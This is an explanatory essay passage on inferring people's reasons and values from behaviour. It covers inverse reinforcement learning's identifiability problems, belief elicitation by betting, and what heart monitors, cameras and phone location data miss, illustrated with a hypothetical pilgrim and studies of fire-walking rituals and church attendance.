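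Some researchers train language models to write out their reasoning about a person's choice before forecasting it, and reward them when the forecast is correct. Wang considers this the strongest evidence so far that a model can capture a person's reasons, because the reasoning is part of a process trained to predict the choice correctly. But he notes that the model may not use the written reasoning to reach its forecast, and even if it does, the person may have chosen for different reasons.

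Binz and colleagues show how prediction can contribute to an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model called DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people picked the product with more good ratings and used the best expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had not, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A formula that blended the two rules scored 71.7, matching Centaur, and is simple enough for a person to read and understand. Comparing the first formula with Centaur revealed that DeepSeek-R1's plausible explanation was incomplete and where to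 look for the mistake, although Centaur did not supply the new explanation. The new formula still needs to be tested on people whose choices were not used to develop it.

Wang's standard for explanation also covers more than reasons for acting. On his account, the order in which a person looked at the options, or how strongly she dislikes losses, could explain her decision. Either might have caused the decision without being her reason for it. If Ana kept walking partly because she sleeps badly in hostels and is always up by six, that would help to explain her early starts, but it is not her reason for making the pilgrimage.

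### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test whether a system has captured someone's reason for a choice by changing the circumstances the reason depends on and checking whether the system's forecast changes along with the person's behaviour. Wang recommends similar tests, in which experimenters withhold, swap or alter the outcomes a model has to account for.

Suppose 400 volunteers spend fifteen minutes a day copying out old parish registers. Each has promised a local historian to finish the job, and each also receives a small daily payment. Halfway through, researchers ask the volunteers which keeps them going, and half say the promise and half say the money. The historian then releases some volunteers, chosen at random, from the promise, but their payments continue. The others stop being paid but are still bound by their promise.

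| What the volunteer says keeps her going | If the historian releases her | If the payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | She should stop | She should continue |
| The money | She should continue | She should stop |

If the two kinds of volunteer have worked equally regularly so far, a system that has only their work records must make the same forecast for both. Suppose 80% then behave as their answers imply. Half of all the volunteers will continue, so this system's best forecast is a 50% chance for everyone, which scores 0.69. A system that also has the answers, and uses them well, would score about 0.50.

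The researchers could also deliberately give the system another volunteer's answers. If its forecasts stayed the same, it was not using the answers, however often its explanations mentioned them. The system should also write its explanation before it learns what the volunteer did, since otherwise it could fit the explanation to the result.

The most informative volunteers would be those whose actions don't match what they said. A volunteer might say she keeps working because she promised to, then quit the day the payments stop. If a system predicted that she would continue, it has captured the reason she reported but missed the one that moved her. A system that correctly predicted she would quit has found something in her record that her answer left out, perhaps that she never worked on days when payment was late. The researchers would have to interpret her quitting carefully, because losing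 the money might have offended her, giving her a new reason to stop as well as removing an old reason to continue.

It would be unethical to run such a test on Ana by inventing a priest to release her from her vow. Even a better-designed experiment would face another difficulty. Suppose the vow and the month away from her job are each enough to keep her walking. If a real priest released her, she would continue for the holiday, and if her office closed for the month, she would continue because of the vow. Removing either reason alone would not stop her, so a system could predict this perfectly without showing which reason she was walking for.

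## Whether values can be worked out from behaviour

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring someone's values from her behaviour. A reward function represents those values by assigning a number to each outcome or action according to how much she values it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Decades earlier, economists had worked on a similar problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets.

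### Working backwards from actions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and a computer searches for the behaviour that brings the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the rewards. A researcher lists the situations a person can be in, the actions available in each, and where each action is likely to lead. For Ana, a situation might be her place on the route and the state of her knee, and each morning she can walk on or go home. The researcher then records what she does in every situation, which is called her policy. The researcher must also assume how her values lead to her actions, usually that she picks whatever brings the most total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, and perhaps with some random mistakes. A computer then searches for rewards that would make someone who chooses this way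 behave as Ana did.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that this search has many answers. The extreme case, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) mentions, is a reward of zero for everything. If nothing matters to Ana, walking for thirty days is as rational as anything else she could do.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of Ana's rewards changes none of her choices, and nobody would say that it changes her values. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguish this kind from ambiguity that arises because an observer has watched someone in too few environments. Ana will follow the road to the shrine whether she loves walking or wants to reach the shrine. Her choices would show which only at a fork where the better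 walk leads somewhere else.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it could misdescribe a pilgrim who nearly turned back each morning, because it favours rewards that make turning back much worse than continuing.

### Four pilgrims who do the same thing

What an observer can work out about someone's values depends heavily on what the observer happens to see. For example, on the twentieth day, Ana expects the rest of the walk to cause her 10 units of pain. She walks on if the probability she gives to arriving, multiplied by the value she places on arriving, is more than 10. Her knee is the only obstacle so far.

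A confident Ana has a belief of 0.9 and gives arriving a value of 20, while a doubtful Ana has a belief of 0.3 and gives it a value of 60. Belief multiplied by value is 18 for both, so both keep walking, and both would give up if the pain rose above 18.

Forecasters then announce that snow has an even chance of closing the last pass, which halves each woman's belief, whatever she thinks of her knee. The confident Ana now gets 0.45 × 20 = 9 and the doubtful Ana gets 0.15 × 60 = 9, so both go home. News that multiplies both beliefs by the same fraction can never make the two women act differently, because their products stay equal.

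Evidence about the knee works differently. Suppose a scan gives a bad result that is four times as likely if the knee will fail as if it will hold. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, this divides the odds of arriving by four. The confident Ana's odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which is a belief of 0.69 and a product of 13.8, so she walks on. The doubtful Ana's odds fall from 3:7 to 3:28, her product falls to 5.8, and she goes home. But the observer has to know how much weight each woman gives the scan. If the confident Ana thought the bad result was ten times as likely with a failing knee, she would go home too. And an Ana with faith in Buchak's sense might decline the scan.

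Two more pilgrims show why values are hard to work out from behaviour. One continues only because of a vow that allows no trade-offs, so she doesn't multiply belief by value. The other hates waste. Multiplying her belief of 0.4 by the value of 20 she places on arriving gives only 8, but she adds half a unit for each day already walked, which brings her total to 18 after twenty days.

| | Before any news | Snow forecast | Bad scan | A priest releases her from the vow |
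|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Walks on (18) | Goes home (9) | Walks on (13.8) | Walks on (18) |
| Doubtful | Walks on (18) | Goes home (9) | Goes home (5.8) | Walks on (18) |
| Bound by a vow | Walks on | Walks on | Walks on | Goes home |
| Hates waste | Walks on (18) | Walks on (14) | Walks on (12.9) | Walks on (18) |

Each row is different, so the three tests together would identify the pilgrim. The timing of the snow would also help identify the Ana who hates waste. On the second day, with a healthier knee and a belief of 0.8, her figure would have fallen from 17 before the forecast to 9 after it, and she would have gone home.

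But Ana makes the walk only once. If she goes home because of the snow, she will not be on the road when the scan results arrive. An observer could run the tests on many pilgrims, if they were alike in the relevant ways, or ask Ana what she would have done.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether someone is bound by a vow or just places a very high value on the goal. A woman with a belief of 0.3 who gave arriving a value of 10,000 would ignore the snow and the scan, just as Ana does because of her vow. Offers of money might distinguish the two. Someone who just values the goal very highly should accept a large enough offer and, at worst, ignore a smaller one, whereas the Israeli and Palestinian absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues studied became more hostile to a deal when money was added to it.

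### Betting on a vow

Betting seems an easy way to tell the confident Ana from the doubtful one. Each could be offered a ticket that pays €100 if she arrives. The confident Ana should pay up to €90 and the doubtful Ana up to €30, however much either values the shrine.

This works only if money is worth the same to Ana whether or not she arrives. If she fails, she may need it for a knee operation and a long taxi ride. If money is three times as useful to her when she fails, the confident Ana will pay only €75, and an observer who ignores the difference will estimate her belief at 0.75. The ticket also gives her a new reason to arrive, so it alters the behaviour it was supposed to measure. She might also refuse to bet on a vow at any price.

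Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of money, or of anything else, depends on how the world turns out. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses several versions of a famous example in which Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version, if she died, Mr Smith would give up all worldly concerns for prayer and meditation, and would regard money as a burden. He would therefore prefer a ticket that pays out on something impossible, and so never pays, to one that pays out if she dies. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets alone would conclude that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event.

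The problem goes beyond odd cases like his. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the general result that an observer can attribute almost any probabilities to someone and still fit all her choices, provided he adjusts her values to match. He multiplies the value of each outcome by its old probability and divides by the new one. For the confident Ana, walking is worth 20 − 10 = 10 if she arrives and −10 if she doesn't:

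0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

Another woman has a belief of only 0.3. After subtracting the pain, arriving is worth 30 to her, and a wasted walk barely bothers her, at −1.43:

0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 1.43 = 8

No knee scan, good or bad, could separate these two. The snow forecast could, unless this woman would find it a bitter disappointment, worth −30, if her knee held and she then found the pass closed.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed using both a person's actual choices and what she would prefer if the probabilities were ones the theorist stipulated. An observer might ask Ana whether she would walk on if her chance of arriving were 0.4. The confident Ana would say no, because 0.4 × 20 is only 8, and the doubtful Ana would say yes, because 0.4 × 60 is 24. After enough such questions, the observer would know how much she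 values arriving and could work out her real belief from her real choices. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) notes that their system depends on an arbitrary choice of stipulated probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique answer in general, though a related system does.

Tsakas has a way to avoid stipulated probabilities. In his example, a man is paralysed, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of receiving either a new drug or a placebo in a trial. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Only one overall probability of recovery, 25%, makes these figures average out at the known 50%:

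0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50

So she must put the chance that he has the placebo and recovers at 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%. Half of all patients get the placebo, so his chance of recovery without the drug is 10%. She can bet honestly on which treatment he had because, once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which it was. That assumption is reasonable for her but might fail for Ana, because a pilgrim who hopes to arrive by the grace of God could mind very much if the painkillers got her there.

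Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs evidence about preferences beyond choices, which an observer who can only watch people's choices would lack. He later argued, however, that the problem is more serious for some models of belief than for others.

### Commitment

Ana's vow raises a different difficulty, because her walk may not express a preference at all. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) introduced the term "commitment" for cases in which people knowingly choose something other than what is best for themselves, and contrasted it with sympathy. Ana would be acting from sympathy if she walked to relieve her own distress at her brother's illness, and from commitment if she walked because she had promised to, expecting to be no better off for it. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* describes Sen's idea as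 a doubt about whether we can represent people's behaviour as maximising their utility.

A reward function need not measure welfare. It can assign a reward to keeping a promise as easily as to eating lunch, so Ana, who is bound by a vow, still maximises reward. But that reward doesn't necessarily show how well off she is. Sen also discussed people who follow a moral rule and so act as if they had a ranking of outcomes that isn't really theirs. Inverse reinforcement learning would recover this as-if ranking. If an AI system mistook it for a measure of Ana's welfare, it might encourage her to make more vows because keeping them earns a high reward.

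### A planner to fit any values

All these methods assume something about how people turn values into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong examined what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They describe a person by two things. Her reward function R gives a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. Her planner p is the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π:

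p(R) = π

The observer knows π completely from the start, so he can already predict everything she will do. He has to work out p and R. This is a more general form of the problem with the confident and doubtful Anas, where he knew that the product was 18 and wanted to find the two factors.

For any rewards whatever, there is a planner that produces the observed policy. The proof is trivial, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the rewards and outputs that policy regardless. Mindermann and Armstrong single out three absurd pairs that fit perfectly:

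- A planner that outputs Ana's policy whatever the rewards are, with a reward of zero for everything. She values nothing and walks like clockwork.
- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ana actually does and 0 for anything else. She is perfectly rational and wants every limp.
- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She hates every step and unfailingly chooses what she hates.

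Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but this preference doesn't rule out the absurd pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out a description of it. Running the planner on the rewards generates π for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to π, so it is about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

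Choosing the simplest account of Ana's behaviour can't even settle whether she wants to keep her vow or break it. On a sensible account, she wants to keep it and mostly acts accordingly. A second account reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse them back before using them. Her behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer, but on this account she longs to break her vow and systematically does the opposite of what she wants.

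The result matters for any system meant to act on Ana's behalf. If the system has no other information about her values, then whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. This is a worst case, not a forecast of what would usually happen.

### How much the theorem proves

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the absurd pairs are about as simple as possible, but they only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible pair is more complicated. A sensible account of a person has to specify her biases exactly, including details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, between cultures and even from one day to the next. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that an account of someone's biases contains information that her policy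 alone does not supply.

If the conjecture is wrong, the shortest way to describe everything Ana does may be to say that she takes vows seriously and is a poor judge of her own knee. The clockwork pair could then contain the same description, treated as machinery instead of values. The sensible pair would be about as simple as the absurd ones, so preferring simplicity wouldn't help choose between them. If the conjecture is right, preferring simplicity favours the absurd pairs.

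The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct account of Ana. The proof excludes such languages by covering only "reasonable" ones, in which a few basic operations take little code, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

The theorem also doesn't show that Ana has no definite values, or that nobody can know them. Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because Ana's values are facts about her, even if they aren't facts about her movements. Mindermann and Armstrong also observe that people constantly judge one another's wants and weaknesses, and often agree. They take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, and think a machine could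 use such assumptions too.

### Known planners in several environments

One such assumption is that the planner is known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), assume that a person is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones, with probabilities that follow a known formula. They also assume that the observer knows how heavily the person discounts the future.

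Observing Ana in one environment is still not enough to work out her values. If she faces 30 situations with two possible actions in each, her reward function contains 60 numbers. Her policy provides only 30, because the probability of walking on determines the probability of going home. The other 30 are undetermined, and they correspond to how much she values being in each situation for what may follow. The observer can't tell whether she enjoys today's walk or looks forward to where it leads.

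Observing a second environment can settle this. If the observer also watches Ana on a path that has the same scenery but circles back to the hostel, only her enjoyment of walking gives her a reason to set out. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards, except for a constant that does not affect behaviour. Watching two people with the same rewards but different degrees of patience can do the same.

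This addresses Ng and Russell's ambiguity but not Mindermann and Armstrong's objection, because it assumes the planner is known. It also requires the observer to know the probability of each choice in each situation, whereas Ana faces the twentieth morning only once. Her rewards must be the same in both places too, but she made no vow about the circular path, so they may differ.

If the assumed planner is wrong, more data may not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how far a person can depart from the standard planners before the inferred rewards become wrong. Skalse and Abate think real people will always depart from these planners somewhat, so it matters whether a small error in the planner causes a small or a large error in the rewards. They cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which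 found that wrong planners can cause large errors, and that the errors shrink as the planner becomes more realistic.

For example, if the confident Ana squares her probabilities, as Buchak's theory of risk allows, she will endure pain up to 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. An observer who knows that her belief is 0.9, but assumes she maximises expected utility, will calculate that she values arriving at only 18. He has mistaken some of her caution for indifference to the shrine. This doesn't matter if he only wants to forecast when she will give up at that same level of belief. Skalse and Abate point out that an inferred reward function that misses someone's real intentions can still be good enough for imitating her, though not for understanding her.

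### Learning how people go wrong

Another possibility is to learn people's planners from data. This is easiest when the goal is obvious. If we know that a driver wants to get to work, we can infer something about his attention from a missed turning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses this kind of backward reasoning to infer people's biases instead of their goals. In an earlier attempt, Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the rewards in separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties. Learning both together from a single stream of behaviour brings back the absurd pairs of planner and rewards.

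How a person acts on her values can also change as she learns. Ana may set off too fast on the third day because she doesn't yet know what her knee will tolerate, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she cares little about her health. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on people's mistakes treated their policies as fixed, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning how to act on them.

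*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents a method for learning a person's preferences from her demonstrations of a task, even when she pays more attention to some features of the task than to others. Most methods assume that she pays equal attention to everything that matters to her. This method uses a separate number for each feature to represent how closely her behaviour follows her preferences about it. The robot then directs her attention to features that her first demonstrations left unclear and asks for new demonstrations. The method assumes that her preferences are the same in both rounds.

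That seems safe for most household chores, but less so in Ana's case. If someone remarked that she had passed three chapels without going in, she might start visiting them. She might have wanted to all along but been too preoccupied with her knee, or the remark might have given her the idea.

### Asking, and deciding what counts as a mistake

Telling people what we want is usually quicker than showing them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it ourselves for several days to show that we want it. Ana could tell an observer in five minutes what she would do if the pass might close, if the scan were bad, or if a priest released her, though no single walk could include all three. She could also answer the hypothetical questions that Schmeidler and colleagues require.

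The theorem also applies to speech, because speaking is something people do and so is part of their policy. Under one possible planner, Ana always says the opposite of what she wants. To learn from her answers, the observer must assume that she usually means what she says and usually knows what would move her. He must also know what her words mean, which some philosophers think raises the same problem again. But he can check part of this. If she says on the nineteenth day that she would go home if her chances fell below one half, and the snow forecast comes the next morning, he can see whether she goes. Morris and colleagues found that people's stated priorities matched their actual ones well when they were choosing homes, though Ana may know what she wants in a home better than she knows the limits of her faith.

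The assumption that people mean what they say is an example of what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and an observer can't infer them from behaviour alone. Stating them explicitly lets others dispute them, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

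The hostel clerk and the nun would disagree about Ana even if both knew everything she did and believed everything she said. The clerk assumes that no sensible person ruins a knee over a promise, so he treats the vow as a mistake in her planner that keeps her from the health she really wants, while the nun treats it as part of her reward function. An AI system with the clerk's assumptions would call Ana a taxi, and one with the nun's would look for a better knee brace so that she could keep walking.

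## What cameras, phones and heart monitors record and leave out

The clerk and the nun disagree about Ana's vow, but both know she made one and is walking to a shrine. Her watch has recorded only her steps and heartbeats. Philosophers and anthropologists have argued about how much an observer must add to a physical record to say what someone is doing, and their standard example is a schoolboy's wink.

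### Twitches, winks and parodies

*The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) describes two boys who each rapidly close the right eye. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is secretly signalling to a friend. A third boy then closes his eye to mock the second boy's clumsy wink, and he may have practised the parody at home in front of a mirror. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle invented the example, and the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous.

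Ryle called "his right eyelid is closing" a thin description. A thick description says what the boy is up to, for example that he is rehearsing a parody of his friend's wink. Geertz thought that anthropologists mainly produce thick descriptions. The argument that a camera can't supply one runs as follows:

1. A twitch, a wink and a parody of a wink can be the same movement of the eyelid.
2. A camera pointed at the eyelid records only the movement.
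3. So the recording could be the same in all three cases.
4. The boys are nevertheless doing different things, and the one with the twitch isn't doing anything on purpose.
5. So nobody can always tell from the recording alone what a boy is doing.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because Geertz expects the parodist to exaggerate and perhaps add a grimace, which a good camera would record. But the argument requires only that identical movements be possible, and a skilled mimic could produce them.

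A better objection is that this camera records very little. If it filmed the whole classroom all afternoon, the recordings of the twitch, the wink and the parody would differ even if the eyelids moved identically. The twitch would continue when the boy was alone, the wink would come just before his friend hid a comic, and the parody would make the other boys laugh.

Descombes's (2002) reading of Ryle in *A confusion of tongues* supports this objection. The boy who winks performs a single act, with no separate inner act of meaning something by it, so the camera hasn't missed a second event. "He closed his eye" and "he signalled to his friend" both describe that act, and the second description is as factual as the first. It is true because of the code the boys share. An observer who doesn't see the signal doesn't know the code, but he could presumably learn it, as a new pupil would.

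More footage would therefore settle many ordinary cases, but it helps less when someone arranges the context to mislead. Geertz imagines that the winker might be faking a conspiracy to mislead outsiders. His friend could nod back as part of the joke. To reveal the pretense, the footage would have to show them planning it or laughing about it later, but any real recording ends at some point and may miss both.

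An observer can also have plenty of context and interpret it by the wrong rules. In a story Geertz tells about Morocco in 1912, Berber raiders robbed a Jewish merchant named Cohen. Local custom entitled him to four or five times the value of his goods. With a sheikh and some armed men, he seized the raiders' flocks, and after long negotiations the two sides agreed on five hundred sheep. When he drove them home, the French soldiers at the fort accused him of spying for rebels, jailed him and took the sheep. A film shot from the fort would have shown a man with a large flock, and a thief or a well-paid spy might have looked the same. Cohen had told the soldiers what the sheep were for, but they didn't believe him. Someone who knew the custom could have recognised the sheep as compensation.

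Ryle's layers also help show what Ana's data leaves out. A soldier obeys an order to lower his arms just by lowering them, and in the same way Ana keeps her vow just by walking. Descombes adds that the order of the layers matters. One soldier is told to dig a hole quickly, while another is told to dig a hole and happens to do it quickly. If Ana vowed to arrive before her brother's birthday, her fast pace is part of keeping the vow, but if she vowed only to arrive, she could slow down for her knee without breaking it. Her watch records the same pace either way, but a doctor advising her would need to know which vow she made.

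### Heart rates and happiness in Mauritius

Researchers have made careful physical records of fire-walkers and, in some cases, also asked them how they felt. In *The Fire-Walker's High*, Fischer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2014) studied a festival for the goddess Kali in a Hindu community in Mauritius. On the last day, participants walk barefoot for several hours on hot asphalt without food or water. Some have needles or skewers through their tongues or cheeks. At the temple, the fire-walkers step along the edges of swords and then cross a bed of glowing charcoal.

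The researchers recruited 28 fire-walkers, 22 relatives who accompanied them in the procession without crossing the coals, and 20 unrelated spectators. Everyone wore a heart monitor under their clothes. Before and after, they marked on a 20-centimetre line how happy and how tired they felt.

All three groups' heart rates were higher during the 18 minutes of fire-walking than during the rest of the recording, and the walkers' rose most. Each walker was on the coals for only a few seconds, yet most walkers' heart rates were well above their level during hours of marching, so physical effort is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The recordings are good evidence that the walkers' bodies were highly activated, which psychologists call arousal.

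Arousal can accompany terror or joy, however, and the heart rates don't show which. Fischer and colleagues tested whether people end such a day exhausted and miserable, as an outsider might expect, and the answers contradicted this. Adjusted for how happy people had been beforehand, average happiness afterwards was 18.5 for the walkers, 16.8 for the relatives and 14.7 for the spectators.

The fire-walkers finished happier than the spectators, but this doesn't show that walking on fire made anyone happier. No group's happiness changed significantly from before to after, and people were not assigned their roles at random. The groups started out about equally happy and had similar experience of fire-walking, which rules out some explanations, but people who volunteer to cross hot coals may differ from their relatives in other ways.

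The relatives' results show more clearly what heart rate can miss. Their hearts responded to the fire-walk about as much as the spectators' did, but they were the only group to report a significant increase in tiredness, from 4.3 to 8.3 on the line. The walkers reported no significant increase, although they had made the same march and then crossed the coals. Fischer and colleagues think the relatives were probably worn out by watching people they loved suffer, but accept that the walkers may have had an emotional high that masked their fatigue. Neither the heart-rate data nor the tiredness ratings can show which explanation is right.

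### Faces in Spain

Xygalatas also studied a fire-walk in San Pedro Manrique, a Spanish village of about 600 people, where the walkers carry a friend or relative on their backs. In 2008 the coals' surface reached 677°C, and each crossing took about four seconds. *Images from a jointly-arousing collective ritual reveal affective polarization* (Bulbulia, Xygalatas and colleagues, 2013) used stills from video of 42 walkers and passengers. An assistant chose five images of each person at each of five stages of the crossing. Nine people from northern Spain judged each image for arousal and for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is.

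On a scale from 1 to 7, the estimated valence of the walkers' expressions fell from 4.09 at the start to 3.24 at the end, while the passengers' rose from 4.57 to 5.13. Bulbulia and colleagues conclude that the walkers' suffering grew as their passengers became more delighted.

The evidence doesn't show that the raters were wrong about the grimacing Spaniards, even though the Mauritians reported being happy. The two groups belong to different communities with different rituals, and the photographs show people during the crossing, while the Mauritians described their feelings afterwards. Fischer and colleagues could not question anyone on the coals, and a person might well be in pain for four seconds and elated ten minutes later.

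There are better reasons for caution about the Spanish result. The walkers' expressions went from almost exactly neutral to slightly negative, which is weak support for the word "suffered". The raters knew they were looking at a fire-walk and saw the images in order, so, as Bulbulia and colleagues acknowledge, they may have seen pain because they expected it. The walkers may also have hidden some of their pain.

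The raters thought both walkers and passengers became more aroused during the crossing, which broadly agrees with heart rates that researchers had recorded at the same ritual. Their judgements of valence could not be checked against an independent measure. The raters agreed with one another fairly well, averaging 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they could have agreed because they shared a mistaken expectation.

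To test the original judgements, a researcher could show the same images to new raters and tell half of them that the men were competing in a race. If those raters saw less suffering, the original judgements came partly from the description. The researcher could also show the walkers their own photographs that evening and ask what they had been feeling.

### From raters to machines

AI systems that learn to recognise emotions from images labelled by people have the same problem. A system trained on the Spanish raters' judgements would learn to give each face the label a northern Spaniard would give it. If the raters mistook concentration for suffering, a system that matched them perfectly would make the same mistake and still get a perfect accuracy score.

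Bulbulia and colleagues wanted to know what a local audience would see, so they chose raters from the region. Earlier research had found that norms for expressing emotion vary between cultures. If a company sells one system worldwide, a face that its labellers considered miserable might look merely solemn to the person's neighbours.

Adding sound and bodily signals could help with part of this. A system that recorded a steady voice and a racing heart along with a strained face could tell a fire-walker from an actor calmly imitating one. But the racing heart mostly confirms arousal, which the raters probably judged correctly anyway. To learn whether a strained face means agony or concentration, the system would need examples in which people had said what they were feeling at the time, and much of its ability to tell the two apart would come from those reports. Captions like SensorLM's would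 not supply them, because they only put the wearable signal into words.

### When the body and the report disagree

What people report doesn't always match what a heart monitor records. In *Autobiographical Memory in a Fire-Walking Ritual*, Xygalatas, Schjoedt and colleagues (2013) recorded fire-walkers' heart rates and asked them about the experience immediately afterwards and again two months later. They found a "spectacular discrepancy" between the heart rates and the arousal that the walkers reported.

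Xygalatas and colleagues also compared the walkers' memories with video. Right after the event, the walkers remembered little and weren't confident, but what they remembered was accurate. Two months later they were more confident and made more mistakes. The researchers suggest that hiding one's emotions during the ritual uses up mental resources and leaves weak memories, which people later fill in, perhaps from what their culture says about such rituals.

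We should trust a heart monitor's reading of heart rate, but it is less clear that the reading refutes a person's account of how they felt. If a man whose heart was pounding says that he was calm, he may mean that he wasn't afraid or that he kept his composure, and his heart rate contradicts neither. He could still be wrong about his fear, but proving it would take other evidence, such as what he told his wife that morning.

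Heart rate and reported feelings agree better in other settings. In *Physiological and Affective Arousal Guide Metacognitive Reporting and Recall for Naturalistic Experiences* (2023), researchers recorded people's heart rates and fear ratings as they walked through a haunted house. Heart rate predicted how intense their negative feelings were, both at the time and when they recalled events a week later. People who labelled a remembered event as frightening recalled more fear than they had reported during the visit. Heart rate is unusually easy to interpret in a haunted house because visitors go there to be frightened. A racing heart in a temple or on a pilgrimage has a wider range of likely causes.

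*Altered States of Consciousness during an Extreme Ritual* (Lee, Klement and colleagues, 2016) describes an event that people interpreted in several ways. During the three-and-a-half-hour event, held on the last day of a sadomasochism conference in Arizona, dancers with temporary piercings pulled against hooks or wore weights while drummers played. The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, in the saliva of 18 pierced dancers and 25 people in other roles. The dancers' cortisol rose during the dance, while everyone else's fell.

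The dancers nevertheless reported less stress after the dance than before it. This apparent conflict between body and mind is less striking because their cortisol was falling again by the end, and nobody asked them about their stress in the middle. Cortisol rises in response to good experiences as well as bad ones, so even a high reading during the dance wouldn't show that they were distressed.

The participants' religious views are more relevant to Ana. People who were religious or called themselves spiritual rated the dance's spirituality 4.19 on average, compared with 3.24 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in cortisol or reported stress. This resembles a real-life version of the wink, because similar bodily responses accompanied different meanings. But the sample was small, and a finer measurement might have found a difference. Even then, researchers would have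 needed the participants' answers to learn what it was about.

### Phones in churches

Sensor data are best at showing where people were and how often. In *Religious Worship Attendance in America* (2024), the economist Devin Pope checked people's claims about how regularly they attend worship against location data from about 2.1 million American phones between April 2019 and February 2020. He explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Fewer people are church regulars than claim to be* that he could see when a phone entered the mapped area of any of about 480,000 places of worship.

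According to Anglican Ink's *Americans exaggerate their frequency of worship attendance, study finds* (2024), Pope concluded that 5% of people attended worship weekly and 21% monthly. In Gallup's surveys, 21% said they attended weekly and 41% at least once a month. Even if everyone in Pope's 5% had told Gallup the truth, only about a quarter of those who said they went weekly would have done so.

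Earlier research also suggests a gap between reported and actual attendance, but a smaller one. Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024) describes a 1990s study in which researchers used churches' attendance figures and counted cars in their car parks. They found that about half of the Christians who said they attended weekly probably didn't.

The gap between reported and recorded church attendance depends partly on how attendance is measured. Some people leave their phones at home or switch them off, and some congregations meet in houses or rented schools that may not be on the map. A woman who misses eight Sundays a year through illness and holidays may call herself a weekly churchgoer without meaning to deceive anyone, but a strict count would exclude her. In *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024), Pope says that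 his critic Lyman Stone likes much of Pope's paper but disagrees with him about the cellphone data. We can be fairly confident that people overstate their attendance, but less sure by how much.

At best, the phones measure attendance rather than observance, which means doing what a religion asks of its followers. They would count a housebound widow who prays four times a day as absent every week and an atheist who sings in the choir as devout.

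Records of phone use might measure religious observance better than a map does, because they could detect people who pray at home. If a man in a mostly Muslim town doesn't use his phone for a quarter of an hour after sunset every evening, he may be praying. But he could also be a shopkeeper who doesn't pray and stops making calls because his customers have stopped. Comparing him with his neighbours wouldn't show which is true, but his phone use when he travels somewhere without a shared time of prayer might.

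Belief is even harder to infer from these records. A man who has lost his faith may drive his mother to Mass every Sunday for years. His phone would record him at church every week, and he might also fast in Lent to avoid upsetting her. If he stopped going when she died, that would be good evidence that he had gone for her sake, but until then his movements could be the same as a believer's.

Survey answers are still worth keeping after phone data show that they are exaggerated. Someone who goes once a month and says she goes every week has overstated her attendance, but she may have revealed how often she thinks she ought to go. A system trying to learn her values could need both records, because the difference between them might be the best evidence it has of a standard she accepts and doesn't meet.

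### Reading Ana's watch

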